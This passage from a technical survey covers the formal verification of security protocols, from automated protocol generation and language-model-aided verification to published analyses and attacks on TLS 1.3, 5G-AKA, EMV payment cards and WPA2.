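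Hao and colleagues recognized the problem, writing that on real security flaws they were "very much at the mercy of the logic we choose". They suggested turning the evolved protocols into concrete ones and running a model checker on them, which would have combined their fast search with a verifier more like Perrig and Song's.

### What a survivor has besides a pass

A proof is equally valid whether a person or a program designed the protocol, but the protocol's origin matters for everything the proof doesn't cover. A human designer usually has a reason for each item in each message. They may include a participant's name out of habit, even if the stated property doesn't require it, whereas a search program adds only what helps a candidate pass the verifier.

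The protocols evolved by Clark and Jacob's method therefore have little in their favor beyond the BAN proof, which is not independent evidence that they are good because the search used BAN logic to choose every change. The evidence for APG's survivors is stronger. Athena's verdicts did not affect which protocols the generator produced, and its proof covers any number of sessions against an active attacker. Because only a few short protocols survived, Perrig and Song could also analyze them by hand, finding no errors, and compare them with protocols that people had designed independently.

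APG depends heavily on Athena having no bugs. Of the 407 shared-key candidates, 405 were flawed. A screener that mistakenly passed one flawed protocol in a hundred would have let through about four of them along with the two good ones, so most of APG's output would have been insecure. The same screener would do much less harm if an expert used it to check a single careful design. Perrig and Song were aware of this and treated the project partly as a test of Athena, since researchers had tried most such tools on only a handful of protocols, mainly human designs.

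Minimizing overhead also removes any margin for error. Perrig and Song criticize human designers for adding unnecessary operations "just to play safe", but an operation may look unnecessary only because the specification is incomplete. APG left the last message of its public-key protocol unencrypted because the specification did not require the nonces to stay secret. This is fine for authentication alone, but if the parties later used Nb as a shared secret, an eavesdropper would know it. Perrig and Song also assume that a party can always tell a name from a nonce, so Athena could not have found the confusions between the two that Meadows's tool found in the original Needham-Schroeder protocol.

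### Language models as designers

A language model should be a better-informed generator than either program, since its training data includes many published protocols and the attacks on them. Little has been published on how well language models generate protocols. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to include an equivalent of Perrig and Song's table, with counts of the new security protocols a language model proposed and of those a protocol verifier proved or broke.

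Most work that combines language models with formal tools for cryptography starts from something people have already designed. Xiao and colleagues' system MASTA and *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (2026) turn protocol descriptions into formal models, and in *ShannonProver* (2026) AI agents write the machine-checked proofs. *Protocol Agent* (2026) is closer to protocol design. It argues that AI agents will develop their own ways of interacting and use advanced cryptography in ordinary exchanges such as negotiations and purchases. Its abstract describes a benchmark for this ability but mentions no formal verifier. Automatic screening would be especially useful here, because no expert would have had time to study protocols that agents make up as they go along.

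Researchers have also combined language models with verifiers for protocols unrelated to security. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) gives a language model a distributed-system protocol with expressions missing from one or two steps. The language model fills the gaps, and the model checker TLC tests the result against the required properties. In the version that uses the language model Qwen, the program tries again after a failed answer and records rejected answers so that TLC need not check the same one twice. The paper compares the language models with PolySemist, a search program that cannot return a protocol that violates the properties.

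*Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (2026) presents Syntropy, which asks a language model for variants of an existing communication protocol. Syntropy discards unsuitable beginnings while the model is still generating, then verifies the complete candidates, and reaches between 95.6% and 99.5% validity. This rate is hardly comparable with APG's two correct protocols in 19,856, because Syntropy starts from a working protocol and guarantees only compatibility with that protocol and freedom from deadlock, in which parties wait for each other forever. A protocol with both properties can still send a secret key unencrypted.

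## TLS 1.3: verification during design, and an attack outside the formal models

TLS, which secures web traffic, is far larger than Needham-Schroeder and the protocols that APG generated, which fit on three lines. Netscape released the original in 1995 under the name SSL, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, later took it over and has been revising it for decades. For years, the IETF's TLS Working Group waited for researchers to publish an attack and then patched the protocol. After 2011, practical attacks came too fast for this approach, according to *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3* (Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, 2017). When the group began drafting version 1.3 in spring 2014, it invited researchers to analyze the drafts while it could still change the design.

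### The handshake and its shortcuts

A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which a client and a server agree on keys. They then use the keys to encrypt everything else they send. Without its many options, the version 1.3 handshake looks like this:

```
1.  C -> S:  nonce, algorithms on offer, key share
2.  S -> C:  nonce, chosen algorithms, key share,
             certificate, signature, Finished
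3.  C -> S:  Finished
```

The key shares belong to a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each party combines its own private value with the other's public share, and both get the same secret, which an eavesdropper cannot compute. The certificate links the server's public key to a name, such as a web address. The signature covers the transcript, the record of all handshake messages so far. Each Finished message is a keyed checksum of the transcript and confirms that the two parties have the same keys and saw the same messages. The client usually remains anonymous, but it also sends a certificate and signature if the server asks for them.

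Public-key operations are slow, so TLS offers a shortcut called resumption. After a full handshake, the server can give the client a ticket for a pre-shared key. On the next connection, they use this key instead of certificates to authenticate each other. Parties can also get a pre-shared key from outside TLS, for instance when an engineer installs the same key on two devices. TLS 1.3 handles resumption keys and these external keys in a single mode. A client with either kind can send encrypted data with its first message, before the server replies.

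The server can accept a pre-shared key, refuse it and fall back to a full handshake, or ask for a different key share. After the handshake, either party can replace its keys, and the server can issue more tickets. These events can occur in many orders, across a chain of resumed connections, while an attacker runs other sessions.

### Late client authentication in draft 10

In *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016) wrote a formal model of draft 10 for Tamarin. Their lemmas covered server authentication, optional client authentication, handshake integrity, and the secrecy and forward secrecy of the session keys. Using intermediate lemmas, Tamarin proved that draft 10 met its goals in every combination of client, server and attacker behavior in the model, including resumption.

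The working group also wanted to let servers request a client's certificate after the handshake. A shop, for example, could let visitors browse anonymously and identify them only at checkout. The client would reply with its certificate and a signature over a hash of the handshake messages, which was supposed to tie its identity to that connection. When Cremers and colleagues added this mechanism to their formal model, they found that an attacker could impersonate a client.

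As in Lowe's attack, Alice connected to the dishonest Charlie, who connected to Bob. The two connections had different keys, but in a resumed handshake Charlie could make the hashed messages identical in both. The hash left out the Finished messages, which would have differed because they depend on the keys. A signature that Alice made for Charlie was therefore also valid for Bob, who would accept Charlie's requests as hers.

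Draft 11 officially added late authentication to the protocol, together with a repair. The client now signs a record that includes the Finished message, so Charlie would have to make the Finished messages of both connections match, although he has different keys for each. Like Lowe's added name, the repair is a small addition to what one message covers. Somebody had already proposed it to the working group, but according to Cremers and colleagues, the group did not know that security strictly required it. A later editor could have removed it as redundant.

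This is a good result for the verifier. Tamarin had just proved the handshake and resumption secure, so the flaw came from combining them with a third feature, and the experts writing the standard had missed it. But Tamarin could find the attack only after someone added that feature to the formal model, which Cremers and colleagues did while the feature was still a proposal.

### The 2017 analyses

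The working group had changed TLS 1.3 so much by draft 21 that the formal model of draft 10 described a different protocol. The group had rebuilt the early-data mechanism, extended the uses of pre-shared keys and allowed the server to send data before the client had finished the handshake. The 2017 Tamarin study by Cremers and colleagues therefore used a new, much more detailed formal model. The old model represented the client's first message as a nonce and a placeholder for everything else, while the new one follows the message's actual fields. A basic handshake in the new model takes up to 21 rules. The attacker can steal signing keys, pre-shared keys and the private values in Diffie-Hellman exchanges, and each lemma states which thefts it excludes.

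In *Verified Models and Reference Implementations for the TLS 1.3 Standard Candidate*, Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi (2017) analyzed draft 18 in the symbolic model with ProVerif and in the computational model with CryptoVerif. CryptoVerif tries to transform a protocol, step by step, into one that is obviously secure, while showing that no efficient attacker has more than a negligible chance of noticing the difference.

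| | Tamarin | ProVerif | CryptoVerif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| Type of analysis | Symbolic | Symbolic | Computational |
| Late client authentication | Yes | No | No |
| TLS 1.2 running alongside | No | Yes | No |
| Forced downgrade to TLS 1.2 | No | Yes | No |
| Effort | About three months, mostly writing helper lemmas | Hours of computing for the full formal model | Proofs guided by hand, in three parts joined by hand |

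The TLS 1.3 specification lists eight properties for the handshake. Cremers and colleagues modelled six: both parties get the same session keys, nobody else knows those keys, each run produces new ones, parties authenticate their peers, the session keys have forward secrecy, and someone who steals Alice's key cannot use it to impersonate others to her. They did not model protection against downgrades or the hiding of the parties' identities. Tamarin proved the six, with a reservation about authentication. In the talk *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, van der Merwe credits the result with giving the IETF the confidence to release the protocol, which it approved in August 2018.

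The reservation is that a server can ask for a certificate, reject the one it gets, and continue the connection without telling the client. Suppose the server stores data from authenticated clients in a secure database and everything else in an insecure log. A client whose certificate was rejected may assume that the server accepted it and send sensitive data, which the server then writes to the log. This violates none of the eight required properties. Cremers and colleagues found the problem because they also examined a stronger property, that both parties agree on whether the client is authenticated. The working group decided not to change the protocol and left applications to handle the problem.

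Bhargavan and colleagues put more effort into modelling how an attacker might exploit old, weak cryptography. They gave ProVerif deliberately broken versions of some primitives, including a hash function that sends every input to the same value, and let clients and servers choose between strong and weak ones. To find out what TLS 1.2 guarantees, they first checked whether an attacker could learn a message from the client. ProVerif returned an attack trace in which the attacker had compromised the server's private key, so they added this case to the property as an exception. The next trace used weak Diffie-Hellman parameters. They added that too, and continued until ProVerif found no more attacks. The final secrecy property had six exceptions, and removing any of them brought back a known attack. A user can read the exceptions as a list of things to avoid, which is more helpful than learning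 only that the property was proved.

Version 1.3 on its own met its goals. When the same server also ran version 1.2, ProVerif found two previously published attacks on version 1.3 connections. Both used weak cryptography that the server still accepted for the older version. After Bhargavan and colleagues disabled the weak options, ProVerif proved the properties for the two versions together. An administrator who installed the new version and left the old settings in place would not have had the security shown for version 1.3 alone.

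Bhargavan and colleagues also found two new flaws in earlier drafts, both involving clients that signed their early data. In one, a dishonest server could claim an honest server's long-term key share as its own and forward the client's signed data to the honest server, which would accept it. The working group added a countermeasure in draft 7. The design came from QUIC, a Google protocol, and a related proposal called OPTLS. Several security analyses of QUIC and OPTLS had missed the flaw because they did not cover client authentication, and so included no property that the attack would violate.

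The CryptoVerif proof makes weaker assumptions about the primitives but covers less of the protocol. The tool could not handle the whole protocol at once, so Bhargavan and colleagues verified the initial handshake, the handshakes with pre-shared keys and the encryption of later data separately, then combined the three results in a manual proof.

### A client that talks to itself

Less than a year after the release of TLS 1.3, Drucker and Gueron's *Selfie* described an attack on connections that use an external pre-shared key. In the 2021 journal version, they call it the first attack on TLS 1.3 since its official release.

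Alice and Bob share a key, and each can act as either client or server, as is common among proxies and in peer-to-peer networks. Alice opens a connection to Bob and assumes that any correct answer comes from him, because answering requires the key. But Alice has the key too, so if an attacker on the network reflects her messages back to her, her own server accepts them and answers, and her client treats the answers as Bob's. The attacker learns neither the key nor the data, but Alice completes a session that she believes is with Bob, even though he may have been offline the whole time. The session therefore fails to provide even aliveness, the weakest of Lowe's four grades of authentication.

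The attack works because TLS does not require parties using a pre-shared key to identify themselves. The older Needham-Schroeder protocol had a similar omission, since its message 2 did not name Bob. Reflection attacks were also well known. Wong (2019), in the mailing-list thread *selfie attack*, quotes a participant who called the problem "obvious in a sense" but easy for designers to overlook. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of TLS, but the fault is in the protocol.

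### How the proofs missed it

In the blog post *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019), Kobeissi, who wrote the ProVerif and CryptoVerif study with two others, explains how both formal models missed the attack. He writes that the ProVerif model counted authentication as correct if it involved only the parties the key belonged to. A client that authenticated itself to itself met that condition. The property was true but weaker than what a user would mean by mutual authentication.

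The mistake in the CryptoVerif analysis was in the formal model, which gave each pre-shared key to exactly one client and one server, who never changed roles. Alice therefore had no server of her own that could answer her. As Kobeissi points out, this restriction prevented the Selfie attack but was not in the real specification. The computational proof was valid for a slightly safer protocol than the one the IETF published. The BAN analysis of Needham-Schroeder had likewise applied to a slightly safer protocol than the published one.

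The 2017 Tamarin study did include external keys. Its companion website, *TLS 1.3 modelled in Tamarin*, goes through the specification passage by passage and explains how the model represents each part. One rule creates an external key for "two unauthenticated peers", and the commentary leaves precise authentication properties for such keys to future work. The main authentication lemma applies only when a client regards the server as authenticated, so it probably did not cover these sessions, and no other lemma would have made Tamarin search for the attack.

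Kobeissi argues that Selfie does little to discredit the verification of TLS 1.3. Analysts were concentrating on attacks that had badly damaged earlier versions, such as Logjam, which exploited weak Diffie-Hellman parameters, and Triple Handshake, which combined several connections to impersonate a client. A client connected to itself would usually receive data that is meaningless to the application, and the connection would fail. He also says the analysts clearly stated what each study covered and never claimed to rule out an attack like Selfie.

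He is probably right about web browsers, which do not normally accept connections from other browsers, but peers with identical software can each make sense of their own requests. If Alice asks Bob to keep a backup and her own server stores it, she may believe that a second machine holds a copy. The defense that the studies were clear about their scope is also weaker than it sounds. Bhargavan and colleagues did say that they considered only keys from earlier TLS handshakes, but they added that "similar arguments apply to PSKs that are shared out-of-band". The argument failed for these external keys, and no tool had checked that it applied to them.

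Selfie is simpler than the attack on draft 10. It needs one honest party and one key, while the earlier attack needed three parties, two connections and a particular combination of features. Tamarin helped expose the draft 10 attack because the formal model contained all the relevant features and client authentication was already among the properties. Selfie went unnoticed because the formal models either excluded it or included no property that it violated. Rerunning the same files on a faster computer or for more sessions would have produced the same verdicts.

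*Searching for Selfie in TLS 1.3 with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer* (2021) reports that Drucker and Gueron discovered the attack by finding a gap in the proofs' assumptions. The companion website for the Tamarin study would have helped a careful reader look for such a gap, since it marks what the formal model omits and where the properties are incomplete. An AI system that submits a protocol with a proof could be required to supply the same kind of commentary. But unusually many people studied TLS 1.3. Drucker and Gueron cite nine security studies of it as a reason for their surprise at the attack, and few protocols proposed by an AI system would get that much attention.

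### Changing the conditions of use

Drucker and Gueron extended an existing framework for computational proofs to include the missing assumption, which changes what one can claim about external keys. As a general solution, they preferred giving every party a unique identity and mixing both identities into each session. For TLS, they recommended either using external keys only together with server certificates or limiting each key to one client and one server. Kobeissi doubted that anyone could enforce that limit in practice, and noted that unique identities also take work to guarantee.

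The IETF later made the assumption explicit in its guidance that exactly one client and one server should know each external key, and that they should never swap roles. For applications that cannot meet this condition, the IETF also defined a way to derive separate keys from an external one. An application can include both parties' identities and roles in the derivation, so that a key for Alice as client and Bob as server does not work with Alice's own server. The basic handshake still cannot check whether an external key meets the condition, so whoever distributes the keys must ensure that it does.

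## 5G phone authentication and payment cards: flaws in deployed standards

The TLS 1.3 specification lists eight properties for analysts to check, but the goals of the mobile phone and payment card standards are scattered through hundreds or thousands of pages of prose. Somebody has to turn that prose into properties before a verifier can check them.

### How a phone joins a 5G network

5G-AKA (Authentication and Key Agreement) is one of two protocols that a phone can use to join a 5G network. 3GPP, the industry body that writes mobile network standards, developed it from the versions in 3G and 4G. The protocol has three parties. The subscriber is a phone with its SIM card, the home network is the company that issued the card, and the serving network is the one whose antenna the phone is using. A traveller's phone may connect to a serving network that has no information about the subscriber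 and must get it from the home network.

The SIM card and the home network share a long-term secret key, and each keeps a counter of past authentications. Somewhat simplified, the protocol runs like this:

```
1.  Phone -> Serving -> Home:  encrypted identity
2.  Home -> Serving:           challenge, session key,
                               hash of expected answer
3.  Serving -> Phone:          challenge
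4.  Phone -> Serving -> Home:  answer
5.  Home -> Serving:           subscriber's identity
```

The challenge contains a nonce, the disguised counter and a checksum made with the long-term key. The phone uses the checksum to verify that the challenge comes from its home network, and the counter to verify that it is new. The phone then computes the answer and the session key itself.

### From 722 pages to a list of properties

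In *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* (2018), Basin, Radomirović and colleagues used Tamarin to analyze the version of the 5G authentication standard that 3GPP published in June 2018. The relevant text filled 722 pages in four documents. According to *It Takes a Village* (2025), they began by studying these documents closely and talking with experts involved in the standardization. They then matched each relevant sentence to one of Lowe's grades of authentication.

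One sentence, for example, requires that the serving network "shall authenticate the Subscription Permanent Identifier", the subscriber's identity. Basin and colleagues translated this as weak agreement with the subscriber, from the serving network's point of view. For the phone's authentication of the serving network, 3GPP required only "implicit" authentication, meaning that the network's identity is confirmed to the phone later, when the new keys work. The researchers therefore checked this property after an extra exchange in which the phone and the serving network confirm the key.

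Some important properties were missing from the text. 3GPP never required the phone and the serving network to agree on the session key, although that is the main purpose of a key agreement protocol. Basin and colleagues added injective agreement on the key, because otherwise an attacker might get both parties to reuse an old key and then replay old data. They also tightened a requirement meant to stop serving networks from falsely claiming that a subscriber is present. Its literal wording required only non-injective agreement on the serving network's name, which would hold even if the subscriber's only visit to that network had been a year ago.

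The researchers determined what each property depends on by proving it under a set of assumptions, then removing the assumptions one at a time and having Tamarin find the resulting attacks. The analysis used 124 lemmas and took about five hours of computing. Writing the strategies that guide Tamarin's search had taken several person-months.

### What failed in the three-party analysis

The phone and the serving network did not reliably agree on the session key, even when all participants were honest and confirmed the key afterwards. The home network sends the key in message 2 and the subscriber's identity in message 5. When the two networks handle several subscribers at once, the standard does not guarantee that the serving network will match the right identity to the right key. An attacker might be able to make calls that are billed to someone else.

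A change made only a few months earlier had introduced this flaw. Before March 2018, the drafts put the identity and the key in the same message. As far as Basin and colleagues could tell, 3GPP separated them to protect privacy, so that the home network would not reveal a subscriber's identity to a dishonest serving network before the subscriber had answered. The researchers suggested either repeating the encrypted identity in message 5 or stating that the channel between the networks must keep sessions apart. With the channel assumption added, the missing properties held.

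A phone could also finish the protocol with an attacker posing as a serving network. The attacker would not know the session key, so the deception should fail once the phone tries to use the key, but 3GPP had left that check to whatever procedure comes next. The proposed repair adds the serving network's name to the checksum in the challenge, and Tamarin proved that this makes the extra check unnecessary.

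3GPP required privacy only against passive attackers, who listen but never transmit, and 5G-AKA meets that goal. But analysis with Tamarin showed that an active attacker could recognize a phone it had observed before, because phones respond with different errors to different kinds of invalid challenge. Researchers had published a variant of this attack on 3G in 2012. 3GPP had done its own formal analysis of the 3G protocol, partly with an extended BAN logic, but assumed that the phone's and network's counters always matched, so the error that reveals the phone never occurred in the analysis.

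Basin and colleagues expected that fixing this problem would require significant changes to the protocol. *It Takes a Village* (2025) still describes the weakness, and *Active Attack Resilience in 5G* (2025) is one of many proposals for a stronger protocol.

### Splitting the home network in two

*Component-Based Formal Analysis of 5G-AKA* (Cremers and Dehnel-Wild, 2019) also uses Tamarin, to analyze draft 0.7.0 of the same standard. Its model has four parties because the standard divides the home network into an authentication server, which communicates with the serving network, and a credential store. The store holds the subscribers' long-term keys, perhaps in a separate secure device, and prepares a challenge and keys whenever the server requests them.

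The store's reply did not identify the subscriber it was for, so a server with two open requests could match a reply to the wrong one. Analysis with Tamarin showed that an attacker with a SIM card from the same company could exploit this to make both networks associate a key the attacker knew with another customer. The attacker could not decrypt the victim's own traffic, but might be able to run up charges in the victim's name. Success would depend on timing and on how the company had built its network.

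In the proposed repair, the server includes a fresh random value in each request, and the store repeats it in the reply. The serving network and the server do the same with a value of their own. If the phone instead chose one value for the whole session, honest sessions would no longer get mixed up by accident, but an attacker could deliberately reuse a value to cause the same confusion.

Cremers and Dehnel-Wild had extracted nine properties from the standard, and only two held for the draft. Five held with the random values, and all nine held once they also added the serving network's name to the checksum, the same repair the other group had proposed.

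### Why two careful analyses disagreed

Both groups used the same tool and grades of authentication and gave the attacker full control of the radio link. Yet each found a serious problem that the other's formal model could not have shown. Basin and colleagues treated the home network as one party because they thought very few properties needed more detail. Their formal model therefore has no messages between the server and the store that could be misdirected. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild left out the procedure for resynchronizing mismatched counters, which includes the error that lets an attacker trace a phone. They also worked from a draft that still sent the identity together with the key. They considered combining everything in one formal model, but thought this was not yet feasible.

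The groups also reached different verdicts on a finding they shared, that an attacker can mislead a phone about the serving network's name. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild counted this as an authentication failure, while acknowledging that 3GPP's text excludes the case. Basin and colleagues reported that the phone does get the required assurance if it confirms the key afterwards, because 3GPP had asked only for implicit authentication. A person or language model extracting properties from such a text has to choose an interpretation, and Tamarin will check whichever one it is given.

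The term "secure channel" was equally open to interpretation. 3GPP required the links between and inside the networks to provide confidentiality, authenticity and protection against replay. Both groups modelled channels with only these guarantees, so a message arrives unread and unaltered but could end up in the wrong session. A programmer might assume that a secure connection also matches each response to its request. A formal model that made this assumption would have hidden the confusion between sessions in both places.

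Real networks may well have such connections. Basin and colleagues thought the channel between the two networks would need to keep sessions apart anyway, for reliability. But a mechanism that prevents accidental mix-ups may fail against someone who is trying to cause them, as Cremers and Dehnel-Wild's example of a value chosen by the phone shows. If security depends on the mechanism, the standard should specify it.

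When Cremers and Dehnel-Wild reported the problem, some members of 3GPP's security group disagreed, replying that individual vendors could add protection if they wanted it. Experts at a global carrier helped the researchers submit a change request, and in April 2018 the group accepted that the confusion could arise. It asked another 3GPP group whether another part of the standard already prevented it, and attached a second carrier's version of the repair. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild welcomed this progress but wrote that version 15.1.0, the latest at the time, still had the problem. They could not test how many real networks were vulnerable because carriers do not publish their implementations.

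The problem should have been familiar to 3GPP, because in 2012 two other researchers had described a very similar confusion between the serving and home networks of earlier generations. None of 3GPP's replies mentioned their finding.

### Forty ways to pay by card

EMV, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, is the worldwide standard for chip cards. Its specification is more than 2,000 pages long. Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo spent over six months of full-time work turning it into a precise description and a formal model for Tamarin for their paper *The EMV Standard* (2020). To settle ambiguities, they compared the text with records of more than 30 real payments.

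A payment involves a card, a shop's terminal and the bank that issued the card. The card produces a keyed checksum for the bank. The terminal cannot verify this checksum because it does not have the key, but many cards can also produce a signature that the terminal can verify. Earlier formal models merged the terminal and the bank into one party, so the terminal in those models could verify the checksum.

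The researchers checked three main properties. The bank must not decline a payment that the terminal has already accepted. The terminal must have injective agreement with the card, and with the bank if the bank approves the payment online. The bank must have injective agreement with the card and the terminal. The parties must agree on the card number and other payment data, including how the terminal verified the cardholder, for instance by PIN or by fingerprint on a phone. The researchers also used a lemma to check that an honest payment could go through, which guards against vacuous proofs.

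The EMV payment card standard has many options, and verifying a single formal model of all of them would have found an attack on the weakest combination and revealed little about the others. Basin and colleagues therefore generated a separate formal model for each of 40 configurations. The configurations differ in whether the customer inserts or taps the card, how the card authenticates itself, how the terminal verifies the cardholder, and either the size of the payment or whether the bank approves it online.

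| | Contact | Visa contactless | Mastercard contactless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 24 | 4 | 12 |
| Not applicable | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| All properties proved | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| At least one property failed | 16 | 3 | 4 |

Many of the failures involved older cards or attacks that would be hard to carry out. The most serious one affected large contactless payments with Visa cards. In the usual configuration, no checksum or signature covered the data the card sends to the terminal about how to verify the cardholder. Someone with a stolen card could exploit this to pay without the PIN. The researchers confirmed the flaw at real terminals, using their own cards and paying for everything they bought. They made one of these payments, for about $190, at a staffed till.

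Another failure affects small payments that a terminal accepts without contacting the bank. With Visa cards and older Mastercard cards, the signature does not cover the checksum meant for the bank. The terminal may therefore accept a payment with an invalid checksum, and the bank will decline the payment after the customer has left with the goods. Basin and colleagues did not try this in a shop because it would have defrauded the merchant.

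The standard already contained a secure configuration for large Visa payments, in which the card signs the relevant data and the terminal verifies the signature. None of the more than ten terminals the researchers tested used it, and they proposed making it compulsory. To also protect small payments, terminals would either send every payment to the bank for approval or use a signature that covers more data. The researchers verified these repairs in Tamarin. All the repairs except the extended signature need only a software update for terminals and no new cards.

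### Attacks beyond the proofs

The 2020 analysis found no major problems with modern Mastercard cards. A year later, the same three researchers showed in *Card Brand Mixup Attack* that a criminal could make large payments with a Mastercard card without its PIN by getting the terminal to treat it as a Visa card. Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on contactless cards, that in the original formal model, a payment the terminal handled as Visa could never reach Mastercard's network. The proofs were valid but did not cover the attack, as with the Selfie attack on TLS. The three researchers then extended the model to include such payments and used it to verify repairs.

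Tamarin also did not find a similar PIN attack on Visa cards that Galloway and Yunusov had found. According to Basin and colleagues, EMV's general definition of the card's checksum covers the data that this attack changes, but Visa's proprietary version does not. The formal model followed EMV's published definition. An analyst with only the public standard cannot easily avoid this problem, which is one reason Hofmeier and colleagues recommend combining formal verification with tests on real systems.

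### What the card networks did

Mastercard responded to the mixup attack by checking on its own network that a card's number matches the brand the terminal selected, and tests showed that this worked. But the card and terminal still chose the brand through unprotected messages, and a later attack on Maestro cards exploited the same weakness. That attack built on *Inducing Authentication Failures to Bypass Credit Card PINs*, by Basin, Schaller and Toro-Pozo, which showed that a terminal does not always decline a payment when the card's authentication fails.

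Visa learned of the PIN flaw in April 2020. In a statement printed in eeNews Europe's *Updated*, Visa said researchers had studied staged attacks on contactless cards for nearly ten years without any reports of such fraud, and that these schemes had proved impractical. The lack of reported fraud is weak evidence about future fraud. Criminals in France and Belgium are believed to have stolen about €600,000 in 2010 and 2011 with an earlier attack on EMV's PIN check, even though that attack needed hardware much harder to hide than a phone. In 2025, Hofmeier and colleagues still listed the unprotected Visa data among EMV's flaws.

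Responsibility can also be unclear when several companies are involved. The University of Surrey's *Visa and Apple Pay vulnerabilities leaves iPhone users open to payment fraud* describes a way to make payments from a locked iPhone with a Visa card set up for public transport. Apple proposed that Visa add a check, according to Hofmeier and colleagues. Mastercard's version of the protocol already had a check that limited the attack to transport terminals.

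A payment company may have a commercial reason to leave a flaw in place. Hofmeier and colleagues point out that stricter checks also reject some legitimate payments, and that the lost business can cost more than the fraud. Tamarin can check whether a configuration meets a property, but not whether the property is worth that cost. The company may not bear the fraud losses itself, since EMV's liability rules can shift them from banks to customers or merchants. Basin and colleagues argue that this shift is unjustified for Visa contactless payments as long as a thief can avoid the PIN.

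## WPA2 and weak primitives: attacks that ideal models cannot show

Lowe's attack on Needham-Schroeder and the Selfie attack would both work even if the encryption were perfect. But a protocol can also fail because it uses a sound primitive in a way the primitive's designers warned against, or because a primitive is weaker than the formal model assumes. WPA2, which protects most Wi-Fi networks, misused a sound primitive in this way, and a published proof of its security did not reveal the problem.

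### How a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network

WPA2 is part of a standard of more than 3,000 pages from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). A laptop and a router start with a shared secret, which on a home network comes from the password. They then agree on a new session key in four messages, known as the four-way handshake:

```
1.  Router -> Laptop:  nonce, counter
2.  Laptop -> Router:  nonce, counter, checksum
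3.  Router -> Laptop:  encrypted group key,
                       next counter, checksum
4.  Laptop -> Router:  next counter, checksum
```

Both parties compute the session key from the shared secret and the two nonces. Only someone with the session key can produce the checksums. The group key protects messages that the router broadcasts to every device on the network. The laptop installs the session key (starts encrypting with it) after message 3, and the router does the same after message 4.

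From then on, each device encrypts every packet with the session key and a packet number, which starts at 0 and goes up by one each time. (The standard calls this number a nonce, although it isn't random.) WPA2's encryption is secure only if a device never uses the same number twice with the same key. If a device reuses a number with the same key, an attacker can decrypt packets. With one of the three encryption schemes WPA2 allows, the attacker can also forge packets in both directions.

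*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved the WPA2 handshake secure by hand, using a logic designed for combining proofs about separate parts of a protocol. Its abstract says the proof holds for "a variety of failure recovery strategies". Others had proved the encryption secure. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) points out that more than a decade then passed with no attack on the handshake except password guessing.

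### A key installed twice

In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack that exploits the loss of message 4. If the router doesn't receive message 4, which confirms that the laptop received message 3, it sends message 3 again. The laptop accepts it and installs the same session key a second time, which resets the packet number to 0. The next packets therefore reuse numbers that the laptop has already used with that key. Radio interference can cause this by accident, and an attacker within range can cause it by blocking message 4.

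Vanhoef found the problem while rereading OpenBSD's Wi-Fi code, when he wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice. The fault was in the standard, so nearly every Wi-Fi device had it in some form. Some software made it worse. The cryptographer Matthew Green describes in *Falling through the KRACKs* (Cryptography Engineering, 2017) how a repeated message 3 made Android 6 install an all-zero key.

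The properties proved in 2005 still hold under the attack. The session key stays secret, and the laptop and router really are talking to each other. The handshake proof showed that the key is secret, and the encryption proof assumed that packet numbers never repeat under the same key. Neither covered the step in between, where the laptop installs the key and sets the packet number.

Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, give three reasons why the 2005 analysis could not have found the attack. It did not model the properties of the encryption. It included only one of the protocol's counters, the one for the group key, and assumed that this counter always increases, which is not true of devices that follow the standard. It also modeled each protocol as a fixed sequence of messages, so it left out the laptop's return to an earlier state when message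 3 arrives again. Any one of these simplifications would have hidden the attack. The 2005 paper's abstract mentions "failure recovery", which a reader might reasonably have taken to include recovery from a lost message.

### What it took to prove the patched version

Vanhoef and Piessens suggested a repair, and IEEE adopted a slightly different one. *Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018) then showed how to bypass both. When a laptop wakes from WPA2's power-saving sleep mode, the router sends it the current group key. This gives the laptop another way to install a key, which neither repair took into account. Vanhoef and Piessens concluded that preventing key reinstallation was harder than expected and called for formal modelling of the standard.

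The 2020 study did this in Tamarin. Its formal model includes the four-way handshake, the separate handshake for renewing group keys, sleep mode, repeated messages and the encryption of packets. The crucial addition is a rule that gives the attacker something in return for a repeated packet number. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
rule Number_reuse:
    [ In(<snenc(m1, k, n), snenc(m2, k, n)>) ]
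  --[ Neq(m1, m2) ]->
    [ Out(k) ]
```

Here `snenc(m, k, n)` is message m encrypted under key k with packet number n. If the attacker has two different messages encrypted with the same key and number, it learns the key. This rule overstates the attacker's power, since the 2017 attack does not reveal the session key. An attack trace may therefore exaggerate the damage, but a proof against this attacker also covers a weaker one.

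Tamarin finds the key reinstallation attacks in unpatched WPA2. With two of the countermeasures that Vanhoef and Piessens proposed, it proves that the session and group keys stay secret and that the laptop and router have injective agreement. These countermeasures require that a device never reset the packet number of a key it is already using, and that a laptop delete the group key before going to sleep.

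The analysis needed about 70 lemmas. Tamarin proved all but three automatically, and Cremers and colleagues guided the proofs of those three. The automatic proofs took about two hours on an eight-core machine. Nearly all of that time went to two helper lemmas, which state that neither party repeats a packet number.

The researchers say they neither found nor ruled out an attack on the patched protocol in which an attacker makes a laptop reinstall a group key and then replays old broadcast messages to it. The properties they proved would hold either way. They also assumed, based on their reading of the standard, that a single connection never runs both handshakes at once.

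Cremers and colleagues already knew about the attack when they built their formal model, which made it easier to find. But the danger of repeating a packet number was common knowledge among cryptographers well before 2017. An analyst could have written the same rule earlier, and would have found the flaw by combining it with a description of the handshake that allowed repeated messages.

### Less than perfect hash functions

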